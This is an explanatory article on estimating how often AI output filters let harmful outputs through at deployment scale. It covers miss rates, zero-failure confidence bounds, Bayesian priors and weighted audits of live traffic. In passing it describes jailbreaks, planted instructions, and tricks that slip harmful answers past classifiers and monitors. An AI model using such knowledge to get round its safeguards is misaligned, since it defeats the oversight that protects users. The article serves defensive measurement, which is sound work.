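# Estimating how often output filters let harmful AI outputs through at deployment scale

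## What a filter lets through and how it adds up over billions of queries

Large language models can write harmful text, such as working instructions for a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such text, but the training is imperfect, so many services add an output filter. The filter is a classifier, often a smaller language model, that reads the answer, alone or with the query, and blocks it if the score it assigns passes a threshold. Filters also make mistakes. The residual failure rate, R, is the share of all queries in which a harmful output reaches the user after every filter has run.

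R is hard to estimate because it is small and the number of queries is very large. Users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*), so a failure that never appears in testing can happen every day once the service is live.

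### From the query to the delivered text

In the simplest pipeline, the model answers a query and the filter gives the answer a score between 0 and 1, which is roughly its estimate of the probability that the answer is harmful. If the score reaches the threshold, the service shows the user a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the answer.

Many services also screen the query before the model sees it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested such a pipeline and sorted each query into one of four end states: the filter blocks the query, the model itself refuses, the filter blocks the answer, or the user receives an answer. A failure occurs only when the user receives a harmful answer. One of the two researchers read 40 answers that the unfiltered model had given to prompts labelled harmful and found six of them safe. Any estimate of R therefore needs a judge,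 the person or model that decides, for measurement, whether an output was harmful.

Real pipelines have more parts. Anthropic's earlier design, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), paired a filter on the query with a filter on the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which a classifier that needs very little compute scores every exchange using the model's internal activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a larger classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the exchange is blocked.

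Both of these systems work while the model is still writing, which complicates what counts as a failure. A filter that waits for the whole answer delays the user, while a streaming filter scores the text piece by piece and can stop it midway. The filter in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), for example, assigns a probability of harm at every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. A streaming filter can also fire on the opening of an answer that would have stayed harmless, or fire only after the user has seen the harmful part.

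How much of a harmful output the user sees also depends on the service's settings. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default mode, the service holds back each chunk of text until the filter has scanned it. In the faster asynchronous mode, the service sends each chunk immediately, so the filter can only block text that comes after the chunk it flags.

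An estimate therefore has to define a failure by the text the user received. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports that its streaming filter caught 95.1% of harmful answers on one benchmark but intervened on time in only 92.6%. The miss rate, the share of harmful outputs that a filter lets through, is 4.9% if a late stop counts as a success and about 7.4% if it does not. In their tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted a flag at any point as a successful defence, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

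### The rate and its parts

Let x be a query. The model's answer varies from one attempt to the next, so for each query there is some chance g(x) that the answer is harmful. Given a harmful answer, there is a chance m(x) that the filter passes it, which for a streaming filter means that harmful text reaches the user. The per-query failure probability is the product

s(x) = g(x) × m(x),

and R is the average of s(x) over all queries, counted as often as users send them.

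Suppose a service handles a billion queries a day and one in 10,000 is a request for harmful content, which makes 100,000 such requests a day. If the model complies with 1% of them, it writes 1,000 harmful answers, and if the filter misses 5% of those, 50 reach users. The rate of harmful answers reaching users, R, is then 50 in a billion, or 5 in 100 million. A test on 10,000 ordinary queries would have about one chance in 2,000 of finding at least one such failure.

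The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that the other 999.9 million queries never produce anything harmful. Lenin and colleagues describe a benign question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs. If ordinary queries drew a harmful answer just once in a million times, they would add 1,000 harmful answers a day and, at the same miss rate, another 50 failures. R would double, and a test set containing only harmful requests would not reveal the increase.

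Multiplying 1% by 5% is valid only if the 5% is the filter's miss rate on the harmful answers this model writes for these users. Multiplying separately measured averages gives the wrong result if the queries that draw harmful answers from the model also tend to produce answers the filter misses, and there are good reasons to expect that they do.

### What a lower threshold costs

An operator can lower the threshold to reduce misses, but the filter will then block more harmless text. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) formalizes this tradeoff as a curve showing the lowest false-alarm rate attainable at each miss rate for a given score. Changing the threshold moves the filter along this curve, and getting below the curve requires a better score or more information. At one end, the filter misses nothing because it blocks everything. When Ray calibrated 23 different judges on a small set of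 examples to miss at most 5% of violations, every resulting rule blocked all actions.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari report counts that show the trade-off between blocking harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Without a filter, their model answered 527 of 720 prompts labelled harmful and refused 3 of 250 harmless ones written to sound dangerous. With a query filter set at a threshold of 0.5, it answered 17 of the harmful prompts but refused 27 of the harmless ones. A milder arrangement blocked only the highest-scoring queries and checked the answers to the doubtful ones. It let 40 harmful prompts through and refused 10 harmless ones. In that arrangement, the output check blocked 13 answers, of which seven contained harmful content and six were safe.

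At deployment scale, harmless queries so heavily outnumber harmful ones that the need to limit false alarms usually determines where operators set the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues chose the thresholds for most of their comparisons so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the filter resisted attacks. Their final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial alongside live traffic. At that rate, the billion daily queries in the example would produce 500,000 refusals a day, while the model writes only 1,000 harmful answers, so almost all the refusals would affect people who had done nothing wrong. The comparison is loose because their filter covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it shows why operators cannot lower the miss rate at will.

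### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A statement that a system fails "one time in 20 million" can support several quite different claims about risk. For n queries x₁ to xₙ, these are the main ones, with their values in the example above if all 100,000 harm-seeking queries are alike:

| Quantity | Formula | Value for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | R | 5 in 100 million |
| Expected number of failures | n × R | 50 |
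| Chance of at least one failure | 1 − (1 − s(x₁)) × … × (1 − s(xₙ)) | practically 1 |
| Failure probability of the worst query | largest s(x) | 5 in 10,000 |

Jones and colleagues define the last two for a model without a filter, where s(x) is g(x), and call them aggregate risk and worst-query risk. The product in the third row is the probability that every query passes without a failure, if the queries' outcomes are independent.

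For frequent, minor harms such as insults or poor advice, the relevant measure is the expected number of failures. Each failure does limited damage and the damage adds up, so halving R halves the total. An operator can reasonably weigh 50 such failures a day against the drawbacks of more refusals.

If a single failure would be catastrophic, the quantity to estimate is the chance of at least one failure, which grows quickly as queries accumulate. If R were one in 100 billion, 5,000 times lower than in the example, a billion queries a day would produce an expected 0.01 failures and about a 1% chance of at least one. Over a year, that chance would be about 97%. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* makes the same point about jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak may seem ineffective after thousands of attempts in testing but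 still work after a million in deployment.

The worst query matters because people can send it again. A second service could have the same R, with 50 expected failures a day, if 100 of its daily queries each had a one-in-two chance of producing a failure and the rest were perfectly safe. Someone who tried one of those 100 queries ten times would succeed with probability 99.9%, against about 0.5% for someone who tried a typical harm-seeking query ten times on the first service. The average rate is the same for both services, but for a capability that must not leak even once, the second is much more dangerous, because one working query can be passed around and its share of traffic can then grow.

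### A miss rate belongs to a filter and a mix of queries

A filter's miss rate is an average of m(x) over some collection of harmful outputs, so it depends on the collection, though developers often quote it as a fixed property of the filter. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, on two datasets. On a curated set of proposed actions by AI agents, it missed 15% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads, it missed 46% of the planted instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate tasks. The false-alarm rates are almost equal, so a stricter setting on the curated set does not explain the gap in miss rates. Ray attributes the gap to the classifier's categories, which were built for harmful content and apply only partly to violations of an agent's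 policy.

The curated set has only 60 actions, and AgentDojo supplies only 35 planted instructions, so sampling error alone leaves the 46% anywhere from about 30% to 62%. But the same pattern appears elsewhere with larger gaps. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) ran the same classifier on three levels of harmful instructions to robots, and it flagged 6%, 33% and 92% of them. These tests used requests rather than finished answers, so estimates for an output filter should account for the mix of harmful content but not reuse these percentages.

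False alarm rates vary in the same way. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined detectors for planted instructions. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in another agent benchmark. An operator who set its threshold using web pages would not have seen the higher rates.

A test set can also miss a weakness if it contains too few cases that expose it. Lenin and colleagues found that nearly 98% of the harmful answers in their first training set were harmful from the first token, so a filter trained on it could do well by judging only the query. When they gave it pairs of answers to the same query, one safe and one harmful, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. They also warn that a rule that requires a long run of suspicious tokens can score well on the usual benchmarks, which contain few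 very short harmful answers, while being unable to stop such answers.

All of this directly affects R. If the model writes 1,000 harmful answers a day, the same filter lets through 150 at a miss rate of 15% and 460 at a miss rate of 46%, with nearly the same false alarm rate. The calculation needs the miss rate on the harmful answers that the deployed model writes for its actual users, and a benchmark supplies it only if its examples resemble those answers. The mix of harmful answers also changes over time, because attackers learn what gets blocked and send more of what doesn't.

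## What a test with few or no failures can show

The most direct way to estimate R is naive sampling, in which the tester draws queries at random from real traffic, runs them through the whole pipeline, and counts the harmful outputs that get through. If the system works well, the count will be zero or close to it, and the tester then has to work out how high the true rate could still be.

### The rule of three

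Suppose the true rate is p and a tester runs n independent trials. Each trial ends without a failure with probability 1 − p, so all n do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves reasonably plausible, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and call 3/n the 95% upper limit. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

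The 3/n rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death and conclude that the technique is safe. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in n trials more than 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this system's rate is below 3/n, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

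A test of 100,000 queries with no failures gives an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate. At a billion queries a day, that still allows 30,000 failures a day. The example service from the previous section, with its 50 failures a day, would pass such a test 99.5% of the time, and the resulting limit would be 600 times its true failure rate.

Showing that R is below one in a billion takes 3 billion trials without a failure. A system whose true rate is exactly one in a billion would have only a 5% chance of passing that test. To have a 90% chance, a system would need a true rate about 28 times lower.

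Published safety tests are far smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a run with no failures on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, gives a limit of 0.57%, or one in 174. For the largest of the paper's eight test suites, which has 2,100 questions, the limit is 0.14%. A model that failed on one such request in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of getting through AdvBench with no failures.

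### When the test finds a few failures

For small counts above zero, the exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. If a tester sees k failures in n trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which k or more would occur with probability 2.5%. The usual textbook interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, which doesn't work for counts this small. With no failures, that interval has zero width, which would mean the rate is certain to be zero.

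These are the exact intervals for a test of 100,000 queries, scaled up to a billion queries a day:

| Failures in the test | Estimated failures per day | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 37,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 250 to 56,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 2,400 to 72,000 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 16,000 to 117,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 48,000 to 184,000 |

The upper limit in the first row is 37,000 rather than 30,000 because the method allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, whereas the rule of three allows the full 5% there.

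When a test finds a single failure, the top of the range for the failure rate is more than 200 times the bottom. A tester needs about 100 failures to know the rate to within roughly 20%. At the example service's rate of 5 in 100 million, collecting that many would take 2 billion queries. Importance sampling can need far fewer because it draws queries from a distribution in which failures are common.

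### Test queries unlike the real ones

These figures are valid only if the test queries are a random sample of the traffic the system will face, and benchmark prompts are not. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Kaur cautions that the real queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

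A clean result limits the failure rate only on queries like those in the test, so it puts no limit on R without a further assumption about how the test relates to real traffic. In the running example, a clean test on 100,000 representative harm-seeking queries would limit the failures from such queries to about 3 a day. This is much tighter than a limit of 30,000, but it leaves out failures caused by ordinary queries. If 1% of the real harm-seeking queries used a trick that the test set lacked, those alone could cause up to 1,000 failures a day. Weighted samples of live traffic can reduce this mismatch between test and real queries.

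### Paraphrases and repeated answers

Test authors often write a modest number of templates and generate many paraphrases of each. A filter that handles one paraphrase correctly will probably handle the others too, so an extra paraphrase adds less information than a new query would. The standard correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of queries in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur notes that even modest clustering matters: with 25 queries per cluster and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

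A test of 100,000 queries made from 4,000 templates with 25 paraphrases each would then provide about as much information as 29,000 independent queries. If the test found no failures, the limit would rise from 30,000 failures a day to 102,000. Kaur warns against using the effective size in the Clopper-Pearson formula, because the design effect is only an approximation for variances, and recommends modelling the correlation directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each template its own failure rate. In this example it produces a limit of about 61,000 a day, so the limit does rise, but using the effective size overstates the increase.

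A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because the estimate depends on how failures cluster. The most cautious approach is to count each template as one trial, which leaves 4,000 trials and an upper limit of 750,000 failures a day. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test with no false signals, counted in two ways. The upper limit was 13.9% when counting 20 components and 5.4% when counting 54 finer units. The paper bases its safety claim on the larger figure.

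Repeated answers to the same query also form a cluster, and their correlation ρ depends on how s(x) varies between queries. If all 100,000 harm-seeking queries in the example have the same failure probability of 5 in 10,000, ρ is 0.0005, and ten answers to each query give nearly as much information as ten new queries. If the same R comes from 100 queries that each fail half the time, ρ is 0.5, and ten answers give about as much information as two new queries.

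Published results do not always make clear what the testers counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and the card reports that four prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact confidence interval for the rate per prompt runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the published figures. Testers can easily make a similar mistake with human attackers by counting each probe as a trial. If an expert sends a hundred probes and adjusts each one to the last reply, together they make up one trial of an attack campaign.

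### Repairing the system and testing again

When a test finds a failure, developers usually fix it and run the test again. If they reuse the same queries, a clean result shows only that the repair works on queries they already knew about. Fresh queries are better, but a repeated test can still come out clean by chance. Suppose a filter's true failure rate is 3 in 100,000 and ten successive repairs leave it unchanged. Each fresh test of 100,000 queries has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance of at least one clean result in ten tests is 40%. A developer who stops at the first clean test and reports only that test will make an ineffective repair look successful.

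After a failure is found and repaired, keeping it in the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more conservative than discarding the old results and starting the count again. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and Wright that showed this. In one of their examples, an assessor who starts with no particular view of a program's failure rate needs 4,602 clean runs to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. With one failure, the total rises to 9,229 runs. Wherever the failure fell in the first 4,602 runs, reaching 9,229 takes more additional runs than starting again would.

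Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can also increase the failure rate by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can give confidence in a fix. Bad fixes are a particular concern for a learned filter, because retraining it on the examples it missed can change its scores on everything else.

### Starting from a prior belief

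In the Bayesian version, the assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of R, and updates it with the test results. Under a uniform prior, which makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the 95% limit after a test with no failures is again about 3/n. The Bayesian version also lets the assessor say that there is a 95% probability that R is below the limit.

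When a test finds no failures, the limit depends a good deal on the choice of prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for an assessor without strong views, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives a limit of about 1.9/n. After 100,000 queries without a failure, the limit is 19,000 failures a day instead of 30,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* treats such conflicts as a reason to use a prior that reflects what the assessor knows, and argues that it is better to be candid than conservative.

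Bayesian inference can also forecast failures directly. Under the uniform prior, if n queries have all passed, the chance that the next N will also pass is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). After 100,000 queries without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next 100,000 is therefore about 50%. A service with a billion queries a day handles that many in under nine seconds, and its chance of a whole day without a failure is about one in 10,000.

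An assessor with a strong prior that R is low will get a much more reassuring answer, but little of that reassurance will come from the test. Someone who starts out convinced that R is about one in a billion will remain convinced after 100,000 clean queries, but the test would have come out clean 99% of the time even if R were a hundred times higher.

Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to use prior knowledge without smuggling in unjustified assumptions. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses whichever prior is consistent with those beliefs and gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. The assessor gives a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The claim to be supported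 is that the rate is below some looser bound p. After n clean trials, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass unnoticed. Confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

By a classical calculation, self-driving cars must drive 275 million miles without a death before an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million such miles, while one who is 10% confident of that needs 476 million.

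The same formula applies to an output filter. Suppose the claim is that R is below one in a billion and the engineering goal is one in 100 billion. With 90% prior confidence that the system meets the goal, about 755 million clean trials are enough, compared with 3 billion under the rule of three. With 10% prior confidence, it takes about 5.2 billion. No number of clean trials can support a limit below the goal, because the stated beliefs give no reason to think the rate is lower than that.

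Caution of this kind can require many more test runs. In Salako and Muhammad's example, 4,602 clean runs are enough under the full uniform prior. If the assessor commits to only a few of the probabilities that the uniform prior implies, between about 39,000 and 52,000 are needed in the worst case. Which prior is worst also depends on the claim being assessed. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who finds the prior that is worst for an upper limit, then reuses it to calculate another quantity such as the expected failure rate, can get a figure that is too optimistic.

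Cautious limits are also hard to combine because their excess caution adds up, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains. Suppose a tester runs 100,000 queries without a failure, split equally among ten types that each make up a tenth of traffic. Weighting the ten separate limits by traffic share and adding them gives an overall limit ten times higher than the one from the pooled test.

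Operators of AI services often replace their models and filters, so they need to know how much of their earlier test evidence still applies after an update. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million miles without a failure and then receives new software. If the assessor is certain that the new software is no worse than the old, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. It can need more because the assessor had independent grounds to believe that the old version met the engineering goal, but can judge the new version only by its comparison with the old one.

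### The argument from safety-critical software

Engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago, when aircraft began to depend on software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is at most one in a billion. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. The first failure would take, on average, more than a million years to appear with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies in parallel.

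They also examined whether developers could shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to data on six programs. For one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults are increasingly hard to find, and removing each one helps less.

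Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. An observer with no prior belief must see a billion hours of operation without failure to have an even chance of seeing a billion more. They found that a good development record only modestly helps to make up for limited testing. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded, and the assessor had no prior view of the method, the probability that the next system will succeed is 11/12.

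The argument applies only partly to chatbots, because time is less of an obstacle. A service with a billion queries a day handles 3 billion in three days, though by then any failures have already reached users. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that engineers can test much faster than anyone uses them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible, and that other doubts then became more important, such as whether the procedure for deciding whether each result is correct can be trusted. For an output filter, that procedure is the judge. A person reading one answer a minute without a break would need about 5,700 years to check 3 billion, so a test of that size needs an automated judge, whose errors may well be more common than the failures it is meant to detect.

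### Combining tests with other evidence

The usual reply is that nobody has to rely on testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the limit on what can be shown depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. They objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. The self-driving example supports them, since a strong prior cut the required mileage to a quarter.

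That prior needs a justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a relatively simple safety mechanism, which backs up the car's learned components and which engineers can verify by conventional means. An output filter has a similar backup role, but it is usually a learned model itself, so 90% prior confidence in an extremely low R would need a different justification.

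Another possibility is to use tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. Kaur measures the strength of a result by comparing how likely it would be under each hypothesis. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%, so it barely distinguishes between those rates. Suppose instead that an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive test like the one above would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide equally strong evidence.

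Kaur's success rates for the campaign are illustrative. To measure the first, a developer would have to run the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a result. Such evidence is also more useful for judging whether a determined attacker can succeed at all than for estimating R, the average over everyone's queries.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be extraordinarily reliable. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which assessors could never assume a failure probability better than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so separate mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. An operator could likewise claim only a moderately low miss rate for each of several filters and multiply the rates to estimate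 how often all of them miss. The product is correct only if the filters fail independently. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, combining separately developed versions of a program improved reliability much less than independence would imply.

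## Measuring missed outputs in live traffic

A live service's logs contain the real queries that a test set can only imitate, but they do not show which harmful outputs the filter missed. The filter marks every output it blocks, so staff can read those and count how many were harmful. The harmful outputs it passed are unmarked, and in the running example there are only 50 of them in a billion.

The number of blocked outputs does not show how many harmful outputs the filter missed. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that if a new trick gets harmful answers past the filter, those answers are counted as passed traffic and the block count stays the same. A rise in blocks is also ambiguous, because users may be making more harmful requests or the filter may be catching a larger share of harmful outputs.

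User reports have other gaps. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) notes that many harms go unreported, that some users do not report content they were looking for, and that rare categories produce too few reports to analyse. At Pinterest, the image-sharing platform where the researchers work, confirmed reports correlated only weakly with the measured rate of violations. Reports are probably even less useful for a chatbot, since someone who has tricked a model into writing weapon instructions has no reason to report it, and often nobody else sees the answer.

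Someone therefore has to label a sample of the outputs that users received. If harmful outputs are common, a simple random sample is enough. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images that xAI's Grok produced over 11 days around the start of 2026. It found 101 sexualized images of children, The New York Times (2026) reported. Grok made 4.6 million images in that time, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The sample therefore implies that about 23,000 of them were sexualized images of children, with a 95% interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In the running example, a sample of 20,000 outputs would almost certainly contain no failures.

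### A weighted audit

For rarer failures, the operator can concentrate the labels where failures are most likely and then correct for having done so:

1. A second model gives every passed output a score for how likely it is to be harmful.
2. The operator sets a chance of selection πᵢ for each output i. The chance is high for high-scoring outputs and low, but never zero, for the rest.
3. The operator draws the sample, and reviewers label each output in it, with yᵢ = 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not.
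4. The operator weights each label by 1/πᵢ and adds up the results.

The estimated number of missed outputs is

M̂ = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the sample. A harmful output that had a 1-in-50 chance of selection counts as 50. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Each harmful output adds 1/πᵢ with probability πᵢ, so on average it adds exactly one, however poor the second model is. A poor second model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

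If the operator selects each output independently, the variance is

Var(M̂) = Σ (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ,

where this sum runs over all the harmful outputs that the filter passed, including those outside the sample. A harmful output with a 1-in-50 chance of selection adds 49 to the variance, and one with a 1-in-12,500 chance adds 12,499. One harmful output with a low score therefore adds as much variance as 255 with high scores. Nobody can calculate this sum directly, because most of the harmful outputs remain unfound, so auditors estimate it from the sample as Σ yᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ².

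Dividing M̂ by the number of queries gives R. The miss rate is M̂/(M̂ + B), where B is the number of harmful outputs that the filter blocked. Reviewers can estimate B by labelling a sample of the blocked outputs. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) used an estimator of this form for a Pinterest filter that decides which posts can skip human review. It estimated that the filter missed 13.18% of low-quality posts while passing 41.99% of the posts it handled. The filter judges content quality rather than chatbot safety, but the measurement problem is the same. The paper also capped extreme weights so that a few posts could not dominate the result. Capping makes the estimate less variable, but it biases the miss rate downward when the capped items are misses from a rarely sampled region.

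### An example with 10,000 labels

Suppose a filter has passed 100 million outputs on a service where harmful outputs get through much more often than in the running example. The operator divides them into the 100,000 with the highest scores and the remaining 99.9 million, and reviewers label a random sample from each group.

| Group | Labels | Harmful outputs found | Implied total | 95% limits |
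|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 highest-scoring outputs | 2,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 1,400 to 2,700 |
| Other 99.9 million outputs | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | up to 37,500 |

The last limit comes from the rule of three, since 3/8,000 of 99.9 million is about 37,500. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the outputs to which the second model gave low scores. Auditors miss this uncertainty if they estimate the variance from the sample, because a group with no harmful labels contributes zero. They get a standard error of about 310 and an interval of 2,000 ± 600, which is reasonable for the high-scoring group but leaves out the uncertainty from the other 99.9% of the traffic.

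The miss rate is just as uncertain. If the filter correctly blocked 38,000 harmful outputs over the same period, the estimated miss rate is 2,000 out of 40,000, or 5%. With another 37,500 misses among the low-scoring outputs, it would be 51%.

A simple random sample of 10,000 outputs with no failures would put an upper limit of 30,000 on the total number of failures, lower than the weighted audit's limit of about 40,000. The weighted audit is still more informative about failures that the second model can recognize. If the 2,000 failures in the high-scoring group were the only ones, the simple sample would have an 82% chance of finding none of them. But each label used on the high-scoring group leaves one fewer for the low-scoring group. To bring the limit for the low-scoring group down to 2,000, reviewers would have to label about 150,000 of its outputs without finding a harmful one.

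The number of failures in the low-scoring group depends on how many the second model misses. Sandoval and Topcu provide some evidence from three safety classifiers and two datasets of prompts and answers. They trained probes, small models that read a classifier's internal activations, to predict when its verdict was wrong. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. If the second model in the example caught a similar share, the 2,000 failures in the high-scoring group would imply another 470 to 4,900 in the low-scoring group. Probes that read only the classifier's own score caught 9 to 49 percentage points fewer of the missed items, because the classifier had often scored those items as confidently safe. An operator who chooses the audit sample by the filter's own score will therefore tend to label too few of the outputs scored as confidently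 safe, where many of the misses are.

Auditors often sample this region very thinly. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a language model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, checked the model on reports sampled according to the model's own probabilities. The sample covered the middle range heavily but included only 25 reports below 0.30 because, according to the paper, errors are concentrated in the middle, where the model is unsure. Even if all 25 were true negatives, up to 11% of the reports below 0.30 could still be positive, so 25 labels can hardly test that assumption.

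### Dividing the labels between groups

If auditors knew how common failures were in each group, they could minimize the variance with Neyman allocation, which assigns each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. In the example, the low-scoring group should get 88% of the labels if it contains 100 harmful outputs and 42% if it contains one. The operator doesn't know how many harmful outputs the group contains and runs the audit to estimate that number.

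For that reason, *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes Neyman allocation as generally infeasible for monitoring. Its method gives each group labels in proportion to the group's size, then favours suspicious items within each group. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave a mean squared error about one-ninth that of 100 random labels. On a breast cancer dataset, favouring suspicious items without dividing the data into groups did slightly worse than random sampling, and adding the groups made it 1.65 times as efficient. On a second set of digits, however, adding the groups reduced the efficiency gain from 3.44 times to 2.20 times.

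The classifiers in these tests made errors on 0.44% to 19% of items, far more often than a good filter lets harmful outputs through. Proportional allocation also works badly if the important group is tiny. In the example above, the 100,000 highest-scoring outputs would get only ten of the 10,000 labels.

### A daily audit at Pinterest

Pinterest has run a weighted audit every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues use it to measure prevalence, the share of all views that went to content violating a given policy. For item j with Cⱼ views and a risk score sⱼ from Pinterest's safety models, the sampling weight is

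wⱼ = Cⱼ(sⱼ + ε),

and the chance pⱼ of drawing the item on any one draw is its share of the total weight. The small constant ε ensures that even items with the lowest scores can enter the sample. New items without a score get a typical one.

A language model labels the sampled items, following a prompt that policy specialists have reviewed. With Yᵢ = 1 for a violation, the estimated prevalence is

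θ̂ = Σ(CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ),

which is the weighted number of violating views divided by the weighted number of all views. The 95% interval is θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The team also recalculates the estimate on random resamples of the day's data, because a few heavily weighted items can dominate it.

In three policy areas, this design sampled 6 to 11.4 times as many violations as drawing items by views alone. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day per policy area, typically enough to detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly rate. Labels from the language model cost about 95% less than human ones. Before using the model's labels for a policy, the team compares them with majority votes of three human reviewers. Correcting an estimate for wrong labels is a separate problem.

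Relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Using the scores narrowed the interval by 46% compared with sampling by views alone. When they raised the scores to the fourth power, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores. A few items that had been very unlikely to be sampled carried such large weights that they dominated the estimate. The number of violations in a sample is therefore a poor guide to the estimate's precision.

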